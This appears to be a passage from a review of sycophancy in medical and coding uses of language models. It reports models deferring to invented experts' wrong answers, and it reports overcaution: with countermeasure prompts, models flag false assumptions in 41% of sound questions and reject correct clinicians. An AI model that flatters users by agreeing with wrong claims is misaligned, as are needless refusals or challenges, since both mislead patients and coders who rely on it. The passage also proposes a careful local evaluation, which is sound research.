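Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it produces an answer, without retraining it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small models (four versions of Llama, plus Qwen3-8B), using 285 general exam questions with four options each. In each prompt, one or two invented experts claimed that a particular wrong option was correct. The researchers tried all three wrong options for each question, which made 855 prompts, and arranged the parts of the prompt in six ways.

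The method, called attribution-guided steering, has three steps:

1. Take prompts where the model followed the experts, estimate how strongly each token pushed it towards its answer, and blank out the five strongest tokens.
2. Record the model's internal activity at one layer with and without those tokens, and average the difference over up to 50 prompts.
3. Use this average difference to shift the activity at the same layer whenever the model answers.

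Steering made all five models follow the experts less often in all six arrangements. The average rate fell from 62.3% to 35.8% with one expert and from 79.2% to 41.0% with two. In the best case, Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct went from 96.1% to 25.1%.

However, a model that guesses at random, or always picks the same letter, would match the claim about 25% of the time. Because the researchers tried every wrong option in turn, a model unaffected by the claim would match it in (1 − accuracy)/3 of the prompts, or about 12% for a model that gets 65% of the questions right. At least nine of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement ended between 24.3% and 25.6%, and none went lower. The steering may therefore have damaged the models' ability to answer the questions at all.

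Accuracy after steering would show whether this happened, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report it. Their published formula also adds the average difference to the model's activity. Since this difference represents the pull of the most influential tokens, one would expect them to subtract it, though this may only be a misprint. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, so a hospital couldn't apply it to a commercial model that it uses over the internet.

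### When a model resists too much

*Cancer-Myth* shows that a countermeasure can make models less accurate on other questions. It contains 585 expert-checked questions about cancer, each based on a false assumption. Precautionary prompts, refined by an automatic search, raised accuracy on these questions to 80%. But with such prompts, models also wrongly reported a false assumption in 41% of questions that had none, and their scores on other medical tests fell by a relative 10%.

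If one in ten patient questions contained a false assumption, then out of every 1,000 questions, a model with these prompts would correctly handle about 80 of the 100 flawed ones. It would also wrongly challenge 369 of the 900 sound ones, so patients would soon learn to disregard its corrections.

Most tests of countermeasures can't detect whether a model also becomes more likely to reject correct suggestions. The biased patients in the consultation study were always wrong, and so were the experts invented by Nguyen and colleagues. Studies that report responses to both correct and incorrect suggestions often show that models that resist more of the incorrect ones also reject more of the correct ones. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, reasoning made GPT-5 much better at resisting a mistaken clinician, but with reasoning it also resisted most clinicians who were right.

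### A test for a hospital or coding department

A general sycophancy score from a model's developer can't replace a test on local cases, because a model can behave differently from task to task, as Claude Fable 5's two Pander Scores showed. The following test uses coding as an example but works the same way for diagnosis.

The department takes about 400 past cases and has two experts code each one without seeing the existing code or any model's answer. The experts then discuss their disagreements and settle on a reference code, because keeping only the cases where they agreed at once would make the test too easy. This is the most time-consuming part of the test. An inpatient case takes about half an hour, or 200 hours per expert for 400 cases, though outpatient notes would be quicker.

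For each case, someone also picks a wrong code in advance, preferably a mistake that the department's coders make. The model then codes every case four times, each time in a new conversation. Two runs have no suggested code, one has the right code suggested, and one has the wrong code suggested. Comparing the two runs without a suggestion shows how many answers change by chance, which Christophe and colleagues had to estimate indirectly.

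The two suggestions should appear where an existing code normally appears, in identical wording, and nothing else should change. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes how an earlier benchmark, SycEval, broke this rule. SycEval compared objections made before and after a model had answered, but of its simplest objections, only the early one named an answer, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also found that moving an instruction could reverse a comparison between two models. If the order of a list of options is arbitrary, the department should shuffle it as well.

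The next table shows invented results for 400 cases with one code each.

| Code chosen by the model | Nothing suggested | Nothing suggested, repeated | Right code suggested | Wrong code suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right code | 280 | 276 | 348 | 232 |
| The wrong code picked in advance | 24 | 26 | 12 | 96 |
| Another wrong code | 96 | 98 | 40 | 72 |

Suggesting the wrong code raised the model's use of that code from a base rate of 6% to 24%, an uptake of 18 points. The department has to follow individual cases to see how well the model distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose the model changed 56 of its 280 right answers after a wrong suggestion (20%) and 16 in the repeat run (6%). Suppose it also corrected 72 of its 120 wrong answers after a right suggestion (60%) and 12 in the repeat run (10%). Subtracting the repeat-run rates leaves about 14 points of harmful changes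 and 50 points of helpful ones caused by the suggestions.

With 400 cases, the margin of error on the 18-point uptake is about 4 points, assuming that 80 cases moved to the suggested code and 8 moved away from it. With 100 cases, the margin would be more than 8 points, so the test could detect a large effect but could not compare two similar models. The share of wrong answers corrected has a margin of about 9 points because it is based on only 120 cases.

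The department can then work out whether suggestions help overall. A right suggestion raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 12. If a share *p* of suggestions is right, the average change is 17*p* − 12(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 12/29, or about 41%. Most departments' existing codes are probably right more often than that, so showing them to the model would make its codes more accurate.

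An audit is meant to find wrong codes, so it needs a different figure, the number of wrong codes the model misses. If the 400 wrong codes in the test had been the existing codes, the model would have agreed with 24 of them when it couldn't see them and 96, four times as many, when it could. The model could therefore be suitable for helping coders who show it their codes, but unsuitable for auditing unless it codes each case before seeing the existing code.

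The department tests a countermeasure, such as a warning, by rerunning the cases that contain suggestions with the countermeasure added. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) similarly compares answers to the same question with no stated belief, with a stated belief, and with a stated belief plus an instruction against sycophancy. The department should make this comparison for right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

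The warning could make the model look less sycophantic while making its codes less accurate. Suppose it cuts the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions from 12 points to 4, and the accuracy gained from right ones from 17 points to 5. If 80% of the suggested codes are right, suggestions raise accuracy by 11.2 points without the warning and by only 3.2 points with it.
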